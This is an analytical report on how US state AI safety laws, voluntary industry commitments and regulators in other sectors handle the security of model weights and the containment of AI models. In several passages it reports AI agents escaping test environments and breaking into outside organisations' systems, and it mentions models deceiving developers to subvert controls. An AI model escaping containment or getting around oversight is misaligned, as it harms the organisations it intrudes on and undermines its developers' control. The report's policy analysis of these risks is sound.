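SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company approaches ten subjects. One is its cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, by insiders or outsiders. The clause sets no level of protection, so a framework that accurately described weak practices would still cover the subject. Another is the risk from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, so the law covers containment as well as theft.

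A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it.

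The attack on Hugging Face would be hard to classify under California's law. It seems to have injured nobody and to have cost far less than $1 billion. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, but it excludes tests designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's agents escaped during a cyber test, so lawyers could argue about whether the escape fits that description and whether the exclusion applies. Anthropic's stray visa applications almost certainly fall outside the definition. The White House's October demand therefore covered incidents that California's binding law does not.

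SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and bans large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Neither ban is limited to statements aimed at customers, so a false assurance to officials could break the law, whereas Section 5 of the FTC Act is poorly suited to such cases. A developer has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

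Only the state attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, which depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers. It covers missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents and, most importantly for voluntary commitments, a company's failure to comply with its own framework.

### What legislators copied

California's legislators built their law on promises companies had already made. They wrote into it that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. New York's legislators used almost the same words in *S. 8828*, the 2026 bill that rewrote the state's RAISE Act.

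SB 53's duty to publish a framework follows the Seoul commitments of 2024, which also required companies to explain changes publicly. The law adds a 30-day deadline for publishing a material change and the reason for it. Its clause on unreleased weights closely follows the White House commitments of 2023, which also addressed the risk from insiders. A developer can put the required report on a new model inside its "system card", the document that companies were already publishing with their models.

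SB 53 mainly adds consequences for breaking the security promises that leading companies had made, and adds little to the security measures themselves. Its reporting deadlines, whistleblower protection and penalties have no clear counterpart in the voluntary texts.

### How the three laws differ

Illinois' *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an annual audit. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

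| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds |
| What a large developer must publish | Framework; report on each new model | Same, but the framework must describe practices "in detail" | Same as California, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit |
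| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |
| Audit | None required | None required | Every year, by an independent third party |
| Maximum penalty for the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
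| Who sues for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

New York's law was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. An earlier bill text on the New York State Senate's website also treated the theft of weights as a reportable incident if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The final law uses California's narrower definition.

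New York kept more administrative power. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will receive incident reports and can write rules, including extra reporting requirements. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office and help pay its costs.

Illinois' audit rules address several questions that the Accord leaves open. Neither the developer nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, assesses the developer's internal controls and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report with appropriate redactions. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, more than two months before the Accord. From 2028, any signatory covered by the law will need an auditor who meets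 these rules, regardless of how the signatory defined "independent" in 2026.

### California's rules for auditors

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, according to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but California dropped the requirement. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire one.

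SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The law directs the agency to consider an organisation's expertise, conflicts of interest and freedom from control by the company it assesses (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The office of Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote the law, calls the scheme voluntary and notes that it codifies a recommendation of the governor's AI panel (Sen. McNerney's office).

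AB 1405 is stricter about who can conduct audits. The agency must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody can sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and the agency can remove those who break the rules and refer them to the attorney general. Developers can still choose not to have their SB 53 frameworks audited, but from 2029 any that want to advertise an audit will have to use a registered auditor.

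### One skipped approval, with and without the statute

Suppose a developer promises that two named officers must both approve any request for access to an unreleased model's weights. In the week before a launch, one officer is travelling and the other approves 12 requests alone. No weights leak, but a security engineer later reports the approvals to the state attorney general.

If the promise was only a voluntary pledge, breaking it carries no penalty in itself. The attorney general could still bring an ordinary deception case if the company had made the promise to its customers. The company might well apologise, restore the second approval and face no further action.

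If the company made the promise in its SB 53 framework, the attorney general can compare the access log with the published sentence. The 12 approvals violate the framework even if they misled no customer and caused no harm. SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations, so a court could impose at most $1 million if it treated the week as one violation, or up to $12 million if it counted each request. Because the amount depends on severity, the penalty for a week's lapse without a leak would probably be much lower.

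If the company's security chief knew about the lapse and the company then stated publicly that it had followed its framework, the statement would be a separate violation, and the good-faith defence would be hard to use. The company wouldn't have to file an incident report, since nobody was hurt. SB 53 would protect the engineer from retaliation if her job included managing the risk of critical safety incidents and she had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law.

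In its defence, the company could claim that it had dropped the two-person rule before the launch but hadn't yet announced the change, since it has 30 days to publish a changed framework. Investigators would need dated internal records to test that claim. If the company had made the promise in a blog post but not in the framework, the duty to follow the framework wouldn't apply, and the attorney general would have to rely on the ban on false statements.

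### Whether the laws reward weak frameworks

A rival whose framework promises only "appropriate access controls" could let one officer approve the same 12 requests, probably without breaking any promise. The company with the more precise framework therefore faces more legal risk, as it does under deception law, even though its weights are better protected.

The state laws partly reduce the problem. A large developer can't simply say nothing, because its framework has to address all ten subjects. If it replaces a two-person rule with something vaguer, it must publish and justify the change, so customers and regulators can see it. Neither rule sets a minimum, though, so a company can start with a vague framework and have no weakening to disclose.

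Legislators dropped stronger requirements from both SB 53 and RAISE. The earlier version of SB 53 required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". The earlier RAISE text had a better test, which was whether a third party could "readily ascertain" that a company had followed its protocol. The two-person rule would pass that test, but "appropriate access controls" would not.

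New York's final wording keeps some of this by requiring a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe only how the company "approaches" them. Most large developers will want to operate in New York, and publishing a vaguer document for California would look odd, so New York's wording may set the level of detail nationally from January 2027. Its effect depends largely on whether the attorney general is willing to sue over a framework that covers every subject but commits the company to little.

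Auditors could help too, but an auditor who checks compliance with a vague framework will mostly report compliance. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill introduced in May 2026, would require a yearly outside report that identifies where a framework needs more clarity and detail to be checked properly. It would also let the attorney general inspect the unredacted report, while Illinois' law provides for a redacted copy.

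### Industry custom in the courts

The New York and Illinois laws don't let private parties sue for violations, and only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties. But all three laws leave existing legal rights in place, so someone harmed by an AI developer can still sue for negligence. They generally have to show that the developer owed a duty of reasonable care, fell short of it and caused the harm.

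Courts often look at industry custom to decide what reasonable care requires. A claimant can use companies' public commitments as evidence of that custom, even against a developer that made no such commitments.

A company can be liable even when it follows its industry's custom, as a US appeals court explained in 1932 in *The T.J. Hooper*. Two tugs were towing coal barges in March 1928 when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed weather warnings that would have led them to shelter. Most tug owners didn't supply receivers at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, because receivers were cheap and reliable, and a whole industry may lag in adopting new devices. The case concerned whether the tugs were seaworthy, but American courts have applied its reasoning to negligence generally.

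An AI developer therefore can't escape liability just by showing that it did what the other signatories did. If all six signatories of the Accord left test environments connected to the internet when they could have disconnected them at little expense, a court could find that all six had been careless. The rule also protects developers that depart from custom for a good reason, such as having a better safeguard.

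A claimant would still face serious obstacles. Many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which could bar claims by a company that spent money cleaning up after an attack but suffered no physical damage. If a thief steals a model's weights and uses them to attack a hospital, the developer will argue that the thief is responsible. Courts also differ on how much a company's internal rules should count, partly because they don't want to punish firms for setting high standards.

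SB 813's approach is close to Hand's. When someone claims that an AI system caused harm, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can show the jury its audit, but the claimant can still argue that the audit missed the problem.

### Ohio's defence for firms that follow a framework

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gave voluntary standards more legal effect by creating a defence for businesses sued over data breaches. The defence applies to tort claims, such as negligence, alleging that poor security caused the breach. The business must show that it had a written cybersecurity programme, followed it, and reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. The law accepts several voluntary frameworks, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology's cybersecurity framework. The Act does not require businesses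 to follow a framework, but those that don't cannot use the defence.

This reverses the incentive in SB 53, because a company gains protection by adopting a demanding framework. Outside bodies write the frameworks, so the company does not set the standard it is judged by. The law also requires businesses to comply with revised versions of the frameworks, which limits the problem Hand identified, though a framework can still lag behind the threats.

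The Ohio law covers breaches of personal and other restricted information, so it would give little protection to a developer whose model attacked another company. An AI version would need a framework that covered containment and was specific enough to test. If legislators granted the same defence for following the Accord, a company could cite its "robust internal controls" and its auditor, and victims would lose claims and get very little in return.

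### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override state AI laws, and SB 53 expressly yields to federal law that pre-empts it. No federal statute appears to have overridden it by early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order can't repeal a state statute by itself. The administration would need a judge to find that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, or Congress to pass a statute. Of the current proposals, Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would leave the stronger state laws in force, while Anthropic's leaked draft would not.

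California and New York can also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to their own incident-reporting requirements if it is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses to follow the federal text but fails to meet it violates state law, so voluntary federal guidance could become enforceable against companies that opt in. It is unclear whether the incident practices that three federal agencies published in October are demanding enough to qualify. In Illinois, the federal text must also require independent audits.

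## Who responds first to voluntary commitments

A company can respond to a voluntary commitment by signing it, publishing a policy that explains how it will meet the commitment, or changing how its staff work. Signing takes little effort, and anyone can check whether a company has signed. A published policy takes more effort, and outsiders can read it. Changes in how staff work matter most for security, but outsiders rarely see them. The evidence is therefore good on signing, fair on publishing and poor on changes in practice.

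### Who signs

The table compares four lists. The names for 2023 and Seoul come from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), and those for the EU Code come from a September 2026 copy of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| Company | White House, 2023–24 | Seoul, first 16 signatories | EU Code | Accord |
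|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere, IBM | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | One chapter | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apple | Yes, in July 2024 | No | No | No |
| Zhipu | No | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |

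Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear on all four lists. The EU Code has 21 full signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties. The first list, in August 2025, had 26 companies, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The reason for the drop is unclear, but all the large companies Euronews named are still on the list.

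Meta refused the EU Code in July 2025, but 14 months later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the Accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (NDTV, 2026). Zuckerberg then sent a draft to other executives, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that Politico confirmed the account with five people, two of whom said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text.

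A statute backs the EU Code, but nothing comparable backs the Accord. Meta could have signed only the security chapter, as xAI did, so its objection seems to go beyond the Code's copyright rules. Perhaps Meta is willing to make security promises as long as no regulator can use them to judge whether it complies with a law. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, so refusing the Code also carried little political risk at home.

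Microsoft and Amazon, by contrast, signed the Code and both earlier sets of commitments but not the Accord. Neither seems to have explained why. They are unlikely to have objected to internal controls, since they had already accepted more detailed security measures in Europe.

No Chinese company signed at the White House in 2023 or 2026, but these were American events and there is no sign that anyone invited one. Joining an American scheme could also be awkward for a foreign developer. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that giving a model to the National Security Agency for classified testing, as the June 2026 order proposes, may raise security concerns in the developer's home country. The absence of Chinese companies from the EU Code is more informative, because any provider of general-purpose models can sign it by sending in a form. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the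 first 16 signatories at Seoul.

Developers of open-weight models differ in how they respond to voluntary commitments. Meta, Nvidia and Mistral have all released such models, and each has signed at least one commitment. But the Accord commits a company to monitoring its models during deployment, which it can't do once other people are running copies on their own machines. A small open-weight developer may therefore decline to sign because it couldn't keep that promise, regardless of its views on security.

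### What companies publish

The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks. In the December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counted 12 companies that had done so, ten of which were among the first 16 to sign at Seoul. California's SB 53 took effect the following month and made publication compulsory for large developers, so later counts partly measure compliance with the law.

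Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of the 2023 commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the original wording, and scored all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. The commitment on model weights became three indicators: whether the company describes how it secures the weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. A company earned a point only if its own material, published by 31 December 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the items, and the whole team settled the rest.

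The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%. Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the researchers doubt that time explains the gap. They suggest that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better.

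Of the eight commitments, companies did worst on the security of model weights, whichever of the study's two averages is used (17% in the abstract or 22.9% in the results). The difference comes from Palantir, which the text lists among the 11 companies with no points but which has full marks in a table. The lower figure is probably right because, according to the text, only Anthropic disclosed an insider risk programme.

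A company that scored zero on model weights may still have protected them. The 2023 text didn't require companies to publish their security measures, and a detailed description could help a thief. Some of the companies also develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. But these reasons don't fully excuse disclosing nothing, since at least one company disclosed each of the three measures. A company can say, for example, that it limits access to people who need it while giving an attacker almost no useful information.

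Other scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92.2% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, largely because those that don't make such models passed automatically. The researchers also gave credit for a positive step even when the company did something else that undercut it. But they disagreed with some companies' own accounts. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but got no point because it hadn't specified that the scheme covered its AI systems.

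Broader ratings produce a similar order. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers in the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* and gave none higher than a C+. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored higher than xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers. Since the institute also relies heavily on what companies disclose, its grades aren't independent evidence that the top three are more secure.

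### Whether practice changes

OpenAI and Anthropic had the two best scores on the 2023 commitments, but in 2026 their models broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems. A regulator who had used the scores to decide where an escape was least likely would have picked the wrong companies. The incidents don't show that these two were the most careless developers. They probably test capable agents more than most companies do, and a company that tests less or never reads its logs will have fewer incidents to disclose. The 2023 commitments also barely addressed containment.

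It is also hard to know whether a commitment changed what a company did. If a company restricted access to its model weights in 2022 and promised to do so in 2023, it kept its promise without changing anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they did because of it. Anthropic came closest to this with a page listing the steps it has taken on each of its commitments, although the page is the company's own account.

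Anthropic is also the clearest case of a company weakening a commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but a new version, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

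If Anthropic had found that a new model needed three more months of security work while a rival was one month behind, the old pledge would have required it to wait, and the rival might have released an equally dangerous model in the meantime. This is a serious argument against unilateral pauses. But frontier developers seldom have a large lead, so the exception could apply most of the time, and companies are most tempted to neglect security when a rival is close.

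Anthropic changed its policy openly, as the Seoul commitments allow, so nobody could accuse it of secretly breaking its word. Regulators should keep dated copies of companies' policies, because the version now online may not be the one that applied during an incident.

### Bank supervisors and others around the developers

Bank supervisors moved faster than most AI regulators. On 7 July 2026 Claudia Buch, who chairs the Supervisory Board of the European Central Bank (ECB), wrote to the 110 banks the ECB supervises directly. She described the latest AI models as a lasting change in the threat from hackers (Euronews, *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats*, 2026). Each bank had until 31 October to submit a plan for defending itself. The order also covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley (Pape, *ECB tells banks*,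 2026).

The ECB wanted banks to fix software flaws faster, monitor their systems better and protect anything exposed to the internet, including software from outside suppliers. Its letter (ECB, 2026) also called for longer-term work, such as replacing technology that its makers no longer support. Each bank's supervisory team would discuss the plan and monitor progress. To give banks time for this, the ECB postponed its yearly IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026).

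InfoCom also reports that the ECB planned no sanctions for banks that didn't comply, though it could compare banks' plans and intervene where it found weaknesses. A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) calls the letter a "material escalation of supervisory expectations". A bank would be unwise to treat the letter as optional. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026) explains that the ECB was relying on the Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law that already binds financial firms.

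Other central banks chose a lighter approach. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called the ECB's warning sensible but said of his own bank's work, "It's not about issuing edicts" (CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*). He preferred that supervisors and banks share what they knew about vulnerabilities. Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued for a lighter touch on lower-risk uses of AI.

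The ECB could act quickly because it already had a binding law, a list of companies to write to and staff assigned to each one. The White House task force had none of these when it demanded incident reports in October. But the ECB was responding to what new models can do, particularly Anthropic's Mythos, rather than to developers' promises. It wrote to companies that might be attacked because it doesn't supervise the companies that build the models.

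Its letter could still affect developers indirectly. Banks have to examine their technology suppliers more closely, so a bank that buys AI agents from one of the Accord's signatories would have good reason to ask for the auditor's report. A promise with no legal force could then become a condition of a contract, though there is little public evidence that this has happened yet.

Government buyers can do the same. Ropes & Gray cite California's certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state, and warn that a standard adopted for one purpose can quickly shape what other buyers expect. They also think companies that stay out of a popular voluntary scheme may face informal pressure as their peers join. Both points are plausible, but they are lawyers' predictions, not measurements of what customers have done.

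There is even less evidence on insurers. In principle, an insurer could charge less to a developer that isolates its test models and lets an auditor check the isolation. But to set the discount, the insurer would need to know how often models escape and how much those escapes cost, and there are few past cases to learn from. No insurer seems to have said publicly that signing the Accord or the EU Code lowers a developer's premium.

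Auditors have an interest in stricter commitments because these bring them work. The first audits under the Accord could be the best evidence so far of what companies do in practice, if people outside the companies can read them. The people harmed can't provide that evidence instead, since some of the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into never noticed, according to PYMNTS.

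### Lessons from the chemical industry

Researchers have studied who joins voluntary schemes much more closely in the chemical industry than in AI. Chemical companies must report their toxic releases to a public register. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to join its voluntary 33/50 programme, which aimed to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The agency didn't penalise companies that missed the targets.

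In *An Experiment in Voluntary Environmental Regulation*, Arora and Cason (1995) found that large companies with the greatest toxic releases were the most likely to join the US Environmental Protection Agency's voluntary 33/50 program. This was encouraging for the agency because these companies had the most pollution to cut. They were also the most visible, so they had more to gain from public praise, and some may have hoped for gentler treatment from inspectors.

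The AI companies with the most capable models tend to sign voluntary commitments first, and their models could do the most damage. Early signing is therefore poor evidence that a company is low-risk, and may even roughly indicate which companies pose the most risk.

The American chemical industry's trade association adopted the Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members agreed to follow codes on safety and the environment. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared the environmental records of members and non-members and found that members improved more slowly.

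They attribute this to opportunism. All members shared the programme's good name, whether or not they had earned it, so a company with a poor record could join, benefit from the association's reputation and put off expensive improvements. The association had no explicit sanction to stop this in those years, and pressure from other members wasn't enough.

The Accord has the same weakness, although its external auditors could expose a company that does nothing. A weak performer would also find it harder to hide among six famous signatories than in a large trade association. A bigger difference is that King and Lenox could compare members with non-members, because both had to report their releases. No public register records how often AI models leave their test environments, so nobody can yet make the same comparison for the Accord.

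### Do early signers want to burden rivals?

The newsletter AI Central suspects that the signatories want a law that burdens smaller rivals. It reports that Andrew Ferguson, whose agency is investigating several of these companies, has publicly made a similar criticism, describing their safety campaign as a moat, meaning a barrier to competitors.

Some of the evidence supports this. The first companies to sign in 2023 seem to have promised roughly what they were already doing, and Zuckerberg's idea for the Accord grew out of a conversation about regulation.

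But the list of signatories doesn't fit well with the idea that companies sign to impose costs on others. Microsoft and Amazon could afford the Accord's teams and auditors more easily than almost anyone, so they would be expected to sign, but they didn't. Nvidia did sign, although it would gain little from driving out AI developers, including small ones, because it makes most of its money selling them chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also opposed tighter controls on companies that use rivals' models to improve their own. "That's called competition," he told CNBC, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*.

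Legislators have also done little to burden small rivals so far. The main duties in the state AI laws fall only on developers with large revenues, so a start-up is exempt no matter how powerful its model is. The critics have a better example in the secret federal framework, because many small developers couldn't see its terms.

The rival explanation is that companies sign because they have the most to lose from an incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed break-ins by their models before they signed the Accord. Another serious incident could bring lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws, and Anthropic was a month away from filing for a stock market listing. This explanation also fits the 33/50 programme, which the biggest polluters joined. It explains less about 2023, when companies signed before any comparable escape was public, and it doesn't explain why a company afraid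 of an incident would settle for promises as loose as the Accord's.

Both motives lead large, well-known companies to sign early, so it isn't possible to tell them apart from the lists of signatories, and one company can have both. The burden a commitment places on a company explains at least as much as either motive. Meta signed when the text created no new legal exposure and refused when it did, while Anthropic dropped a promise that could have forced it to stop work while a competitor continued.

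The motives should be easier to tell apart when Congress debates a statute. A company that mainly wants to burden rivals would favour paperwork for developers of every size. One that mainly fears an incident would accept rules that apply only to the largest developers, including itself, and would want tests that catch escapes even if the tests delay its own models.

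## How security guidance became binding rules in other industries

AI developers made their first joint promises in July 2023, so governments have had little time to turn them into law. Other industries have a longer record. Smart device makers in Britain, medical device makers and fuel pipeline operators in the United States, and online platforms in the EU all started with guidance or a voluntary code and became subject to binding rules roughly five to ten years later. Comparing the early texts with the eventual rules shows what officials and legislators kept.

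### Smart devices in Britain

In October 2016 attackers took control of around 100,000 internet-connected devices, such as routers and video cameras, and used them to flood Dyn, a company whose servers direct web traffic. Twitter, Netflix, PayPal and other sites went offline. The attackers' software, Mirai, got into devices by trying common usernames and passwords such as "admin", according to *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021), the impact assessment that Britain's digital ministry (DCMS) prepared for the law that followed.

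Manufacturers had little reason to prevent their devices from being infected. An infected camera usually keeps working, so its owner doesn't complain, and the attacks it is used in harm other people. An AI developer whose test model breaks into another company's systems is in a similar position, although the developer gets more bad publicity.

The UK government began with voluntary guidance. Its *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018) contained thirteen guidelines. The top three were to stop using default passwords, give outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities, and keep software updated. Others included encrypting sensitive data, closing unused network ports, and making it easy for owners to delete their personal data. ETSI, a European standards body, published a technical specification based on the code in February 2019 and a full European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020.

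By 2021 only three manufacturers had publicly pledged to follow the code. Others may have followed it without saying so, but DCMS also had evidence about the products on sale. The consumer group Which? examined 253 products between October 2019 and January 2021 and found default passwords in 9.9% of them. Only four products came with clear information on how long they would receive security updates. In separate surveys of manufacturers around the world, the share with a policy for handling vulnerability reports rose from 10% in 2018 to 18.9% in 2020. Practice was improving slowly, and the surveys can't show whether the code was the reason.

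DCMS compared a voluntary security label, a compulsory label and a legal minimum for every product. It assumed that only manufacturers that already met the requirements, which it put at 1.8% of the total (three out of 170), would use a voluntary label. In its central estimates, the net benefit over ten years was £3.7 million for the voluntary label, about £1.1 billion for the compulsory label and £6.8 billion for the legal minimum. These figures depend heavily on assumptions, including that the legal minimum would halve the relevant cybercrime. But the legal minimum was the only option that still produced a net benefit in the worst case.

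### Why only three of the thirteen guidelines became law

Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in 2022. Regulations made under it in 2023 set out the requirements, which took effect on 29 April 2024. They cover the code's top three guidelines, but for two of them the law requires much less than the code recommended.

| Guideline in the 2018 code | Legal duty since April 2024 | What the law left out |
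|---|---|---|
| No default passwords | Passwords must be unique to each product or chosen by the owner | Very little |
| Have a policy for vulnerability reports | Publish a contact, and say when people who report a problem will hear back | Acting on reports promptly |
| Keep software updated | Publish the minimum period for security updates | Providing timely updates |

Suppose one company sells a smart doorbell and states that it will provide security updates for a year. A rival provides updates for ten years but never publishes a minimum period. Only the first company complies with this part of the law, although the rival's customers are safer. California's SB 53, which also sets no minimum level of security, has the same weakness.

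The government stopped at three guidelines because its National Cyber Security Centre advised that these would make the most fundamental difference, were proportionate to the threat and applied to every device covered. The centre added that the other ten would do little good if nobody could report a flaw and owners didn't know whether their device still received updates.

The wording of the other guidelines suggests a further reason. The guideline on power cuts and network failures says the right level of resilience depends on how people use the device. That is sensible advice, but it would be hard to write as one rule for both a kettle and a front-door lock. Another guideline mostly restated data protection law, which already bound manufacturers.

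Officials had considered a stricter option, described in DCMS's *Secure by Design Consultation Stage Regulatory Impact Assessment*, under which shops could sell only products with a label showing compliance with all thirteen guidelines. The government didn't adopt it. The Act instead lets ministers add requirements later, but when a minister described the law to the House of Lords in November 2025, she listed the same three, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2025).

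In a survey for *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a report for DSIT, the ministry that took over the policy, manufacturers mostly found the requirements straightforward, apart from stating an update period. Even so, shortly before the law took effect, only 52% of respondents had met the password rule across all their products, 58% had published a contact for all of them and 27% had published an update period for all of them. At least 85% expected to meet each requirement by the deadline. The true figures were probably lower, because only 33 of the 394 manufacturers that the researchers had identified took part, and some of the others declined for fear of revealing that they didn't comply. Still, the answers suggest that a legal deadline focused manufacturers' attention in a way that the code had not.

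The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) can order a recall or impose a fine of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, with further daily penalties if the breach continues, but a first enforcement case under this law is hard to find. OPSS listed none in its published enforcement actions for April to September 2025 or for the following six months. It may have given companies informal warnings that don't appear in those lists. In the Lords, the minister described OPSS's powers but mentioned no case.

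Retailers had asked for some leniency at the start, according to the British Retail Consortium's update *Consumer connected products*. The law firm CMS calls OPSS's approach so far "proportionate and pragmatic". OPSS also has many other responsibilities. It estimates that about 307,000 businesses fall within its remit, and its 2025/26 report highlights tumble dryers that could catch fire and play sand that contained asbestos, which are more urgent dangers to their owners than a camera with a weak password.

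Japan and Singapore also based their own security labels on the voluntary standard, EN 303 645. In November 2025 the British government proposed accepting those labels as proof of compliance with its law, which would let manufacturers meet a British legal requirement by joining Singapore's voluntary scheme.

### Is Britain's AI security code following the same path?

Britain published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its thirteen principles run from designing a system securely to disposing of its data and models safely. Under the code, for example, developers should protect their models and other assets, and should contain an AI system by giving it access to other systems only where it needs that access to work.

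The AI code has followed the same path into standards as the earlier guidance for smart devices, but faster. ETSI published a technical specification based on the AI code in April 2025 and a European standard, EN 304 223, within about a year of the code. The equivalent standard for smart devices took 20 months.

The government consulted on regulating smart devices seven months after finalising its code of practice for them, and published more detailed proposals in July 2020, 21 months after finalising the code. The AI code is now almost two years old, and the government doesn't seem to have proposed making any of its principles compulsory. It may decide that developers are following the code well enough without legislation, but nobody appears to have published evidence on uptake like that DCMS had for devices.

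If ministers legislate, the code's provision on publishing a policy for vulnerability reports would be the easiest to make law, since the 2022 Act already imposes a similar duty on device makers. The provision on access to other systems would be harder, because an inspector would have to decide which access a model needed, and a customer service chatbot needs different access from an agent that tests network security.

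### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started with an advantage over most security regulators, because companies need its permission before they can sell many kinds of medical device. In October 2014 it published guidance on what applications for that permission should say about cybersecurity, recommending an analysis of likely threats, limits on who can operate the device and a plan for software updates. Further guidance in 2016 covered devices already in use and encouraged manufacturers to accept vulnerability reports from outsiders.

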